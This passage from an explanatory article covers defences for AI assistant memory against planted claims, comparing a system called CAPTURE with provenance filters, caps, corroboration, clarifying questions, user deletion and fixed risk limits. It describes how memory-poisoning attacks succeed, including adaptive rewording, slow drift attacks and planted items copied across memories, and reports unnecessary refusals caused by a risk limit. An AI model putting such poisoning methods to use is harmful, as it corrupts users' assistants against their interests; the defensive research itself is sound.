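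Quarantine can lead the system to discard evidence that someone has really changed. If the gate quarantines Ana's single remark that she wants to cut back at work, and she then goes on holiday for two weeks, the system will discard the remark. She can restore it with an explicit correction, but only if she notices it is missing.

### What the tests found

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated histories from 96 users. They also built a matched baseline, a standard neural network that had the same training labels, access to history and ability to ask questions, but lacked the three layers and CAPTURE's continuous model of time.

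| | Recency-based memory | Provenance filter | Matched baseline | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claims that changed an answer | 51.6% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| The same, with attacks by outside testers | 50.4% | 26.3% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| The same, with an adaptive attacker | – | 22.1% | 27.9% | 24.7% |
| Genuine changes followed | 85.7% | 74.1% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly accepted | 41.2% | 19.6% | 12.4% | 8.9% |

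Against the standard attacks, CAPTURE was safer than the provenance filter and followed more genuine value changes. The filter did slightly better against claims in outside documents, letting through 4.8% compared with CAPTURE's 7.0%. It did much worse when a user pasted in someone else's text, letting through 43.6% compared with CAPTURE's 17.5%.

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled histories, since the matched baseline shared most of it. The layers and the model of time reduced poisoning by a further 4.4 points. But removing provenance from CAPTURE increased poisoning by 14 points.

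The adaptive attacker knew the system's published weights and reworded claims to suit them. This more than doubled the attacks' success rate against CAPTURE, to 24.7%. The filter's rate was 22.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows genuine changes more often than the filter, by 9.4 percentage points. The test data contained only 132 genuine changes, so this lead amounts to about 12 of them.

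Another 21% of the successful attacks on CAPTURE in the standard test were slow attacks that repeatedly asserted a small shift. These look like gradual drift, and the researchers don't claim to have solved this problem. Users had only hinted at most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed.

Language models wrote the histories, and the labels came from the program that generated them. Independent annotators who judged 720 events agreed with those labels 83.6% of the time. CAPTURE might have merely learned how its training data was made, so the researchers used a different family of models to write the test histories. They also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench, which contains no attacks, and it revised beliefs about as well as the recency-based memory did.

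In the most realistic test, 40 people talked to an ordinary assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labelled the preferences that the system extracted. The researchers then added six planted claims to each history and replayed it to every system. The planted claims succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE (95% confidence interval 7–18%), 15% against the provenance filter (9–22%) and 43% against the recency-based memory. These results support using some defence, but they don't show that CAPTURE is safer than the filter. The researchers also wrote the planted claims themselves and answered CAPTURE's questions from the participants' stored labels, so it always received perfect answers.

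### Weighting records by their source

The simplest defence is to give less weight to records from channels that other people can write to. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time when the memory ranked records only by usefulness, and almost never when it also scored provenance. That result covers one kind of attack, in which every planted entry had to pass the provenance check to get in.

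The system should judge trust by the source at least as much as by the content, because an attacker can easily write in a confident tone. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes using the lower of the two trust levels and keeping that limit in every later summary, so that the system never trusts a note based on an email more than the email itself.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) shows how source weighting can go wrong. It tested a retrieval score that added a term for trust to one for similarity. An untrusted record scored 0.245 lower than an equally similar trusted one, while a perfect match to the question added only 0.45. All else being equal, an untrusted record could outrank a trusted one only if its similarity to the question was higher by more than half the similarity scale. When the researchers put genuine answers in untrusted records, with no attack, the system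 found none of them and its accuracy fell to 4%.

This could easily happen to Ana. If she writes about her new priorities in a journal app, and the developer has labelled everything from that app as untrusted, the assistant may never retrieve what she wrote.

Some defences also treat contradiction as a warning sign. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), an agent at first loses 0.02 of its trust for writing a contradictory entry and gains 0.01 for a consistent one. Torres and colleagues propose a retrieval screen that looks for memories that contradict trusted information. Ana's new statement would do this if her old one were trusted. Their tests of usefulness included changed deadlines and contact details, but they do not mention changed values.

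*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that trusts memories less as they get older. That helps against outdated entries, but it would also give a claim planted yesterday an advantage over Ana's older interview.

### Capping the influence of a source

Giving doubtful records a low weight isn't enough protection if an attacker can supply many of them. Ana's score was 6.0 when the developer allowed for bias in her interview, choices and behaviour. Suppose the assistant imports fifty documents that all imply a score of 0. Each has the same noise as one of her choices, and the developer divides its weight by five because Ana may not have written it. Together, the documents still have as much weight as her whole interview, and her score falls to 4.3.

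If the developer instead caps all the imported documents together at 10% of the total weight, her score can't fall below 5.4, however many documents there are. The cap has to cover the whole group, because an attacker who controls five sources, each capped at 10%, could control half of the estimate. *Utility Under Attack* recommends a similar cap on the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources. Unlike a large penalty, such a cap still allows some genuine records from those sources.

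The cap also holds the estimate back when the documents are accurate. If Ana wrote them herself after deciding to put her career first, her score still stops at 5.4. The developer could exempt what she tells the assistant directly, so that she can always correct the estimate. But the exemption would also cover any text she pastes in from elsewhere.

### Waiting for corroboration or asking

The developer can also require more than one piece of evidence before the system changes an important belief. CAPTURE overwrites a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

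Corroboration helps only if the sources are independent. If an attacker can plant a claim in 5% of sources, the chance of finding it in two unrelated sources is 0.25%, but if the second source copied the first, the chance is still 5%. The assistant's own notes can also be copies. Yang and colleagues found that planted items spread in all five memory systems they studied, as agents wrote new entries that contained them. Two matching memories should therefore count as one piece of evidence unless the system can trace them to different origins.

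Real changes of mind often leave little evidence at first. Ana might talk to her partner over dinner about leaving her job and mention it to the assistant once. If the assistant required corroboration, it would plan around her old priorities for weeks. It makes sense to require corroboration only where a false claim would do serious harm, and to accept a new taste in restaurants immediately.

A clarifying question is faster. Hossain and colleagues show that the assistant should ask when:

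chance of a wrong decision without asking > cost of asking + chance of a wrong answer

In their simulations, the penalty for asking was 0.094 and the answer was wrong 8% of the time. These add up to about 0.17, so the gate should ask when its chance of being wrong is higher than that. If it assigns a 70% probability that a change is genuine, its chance of being wrong is 0.30, and it should ask. At 90%, the chance is 0.10, and it should accept the change without asking. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the penalty for asking on a different scale from the errors. Without questions, poisoning rose by 5 points and CAPTURE followed 3.6 points fewer of the genuine changes, so asking did seem to help with both.

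CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of interactions. At 20 interactions a day, Ana would get one or two questions daily, and more while her values were changing. She might find it tiresome or hurtful to keep confirming that she wants to spend less time with her family. Each question should include the source of the claim, so that she can recognise a sentence she never wrote.

### Testing a record by removing it

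The system can measure how much a record affects the estimate by removing it and recalculating. Suppose a single note says that Ana has decided to put her career first, and the developer gives it a score of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Ana's overall score is 5.0 with the note and 6.0 without it. Because one note moves the estimate by a full point, the developer should check where it came from.

CAPTURE does this with whole replies. For each of up to three memories that a reply cites, it regenerates the reply without that memory and measures how much the reply's estimated value to the user changes. It drops citations that made no difference, and gradually lowers the ranking of memories that it keeps retrieving to no effect. Human annotators were more likely to consider a memory necessary if it had more influence, but the match was moderate (0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test also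 added about a second to each reply.

Removing records one at a time can miss a planted claim that appears in two notes, because either note may be enough to produce the same reply. When Yang and colleagues used tailored attacks, 20–53% of the sessions that retrieved planted material included both the original and a later copy. The developer should therefore remove all the records from one source at once.

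The test measures how much a record influences the model, not whether the record is true. A sincere statement from Ana that she has reordered her life should also have a large effect, so a system that automatically discarded influential records would discard evidence that she had changed. The test is better used to decide which records to ask about.

### Letting users inspect and delete entries

Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and to delete entries they don't remember creating. The advice about deleting is hard to apply because assistants create most entries without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users directly requested only 4.6% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no such request for 96% of entries. Ana wouldn't remember creating most of her genuine entries, so each entry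 needs to show its source and date.

Inspection also works only if the list is complete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that users could see only part of what the agents had stored about them. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the auditors could recover, but did not always remove it all. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that requests to delete or edit a memory usually failed. It recommends an interface where people can correct or delete individual memories themselves instead of asking the agent.

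Working controls mostly benefit someone like Ana, whose values have changed, because she can remove outdated entries without waiting for them to decay. But reviewing hundreds of entries takes effort. She might also delete a record of what she used to value, which the developer would need to tell whether the assistant had changed her. Marking the entry as outdated would preserve that record, though she should still be able to delete it completely.

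### Keeping safety limits out of reach

Some planted claims will get through all of these defences, so the developer should limit the harm they can do. CAPTURE generates eight possible replies and estimates each one's value to the user and its risk. It rejects every reply whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, which nothing in its memory of the user can change. It then chooses among the remaining replies, or refuses if there are none.

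When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, attempts to get unsafe replies succeeded 23% of the time, up from 8%. But the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed also rose by 4 percentage points, and its rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.8%. The limit therefore blocks some things that users legitimately want.

The developer of Ana's assistant might require her confirmation before it sends money, shares her location or resigns from anything on her behalf. If she later wants to stop being asked about small payments, she should have to log in and change the setting herself rather than just tell the assistant, because an attacker could plant the same statement. This is a small burden when it covers only a few serious risks, but it would be a large one if the developer also fixed how much the assistant should protect her evenings, because the assistant couldn't adjust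 when her priorities changed.
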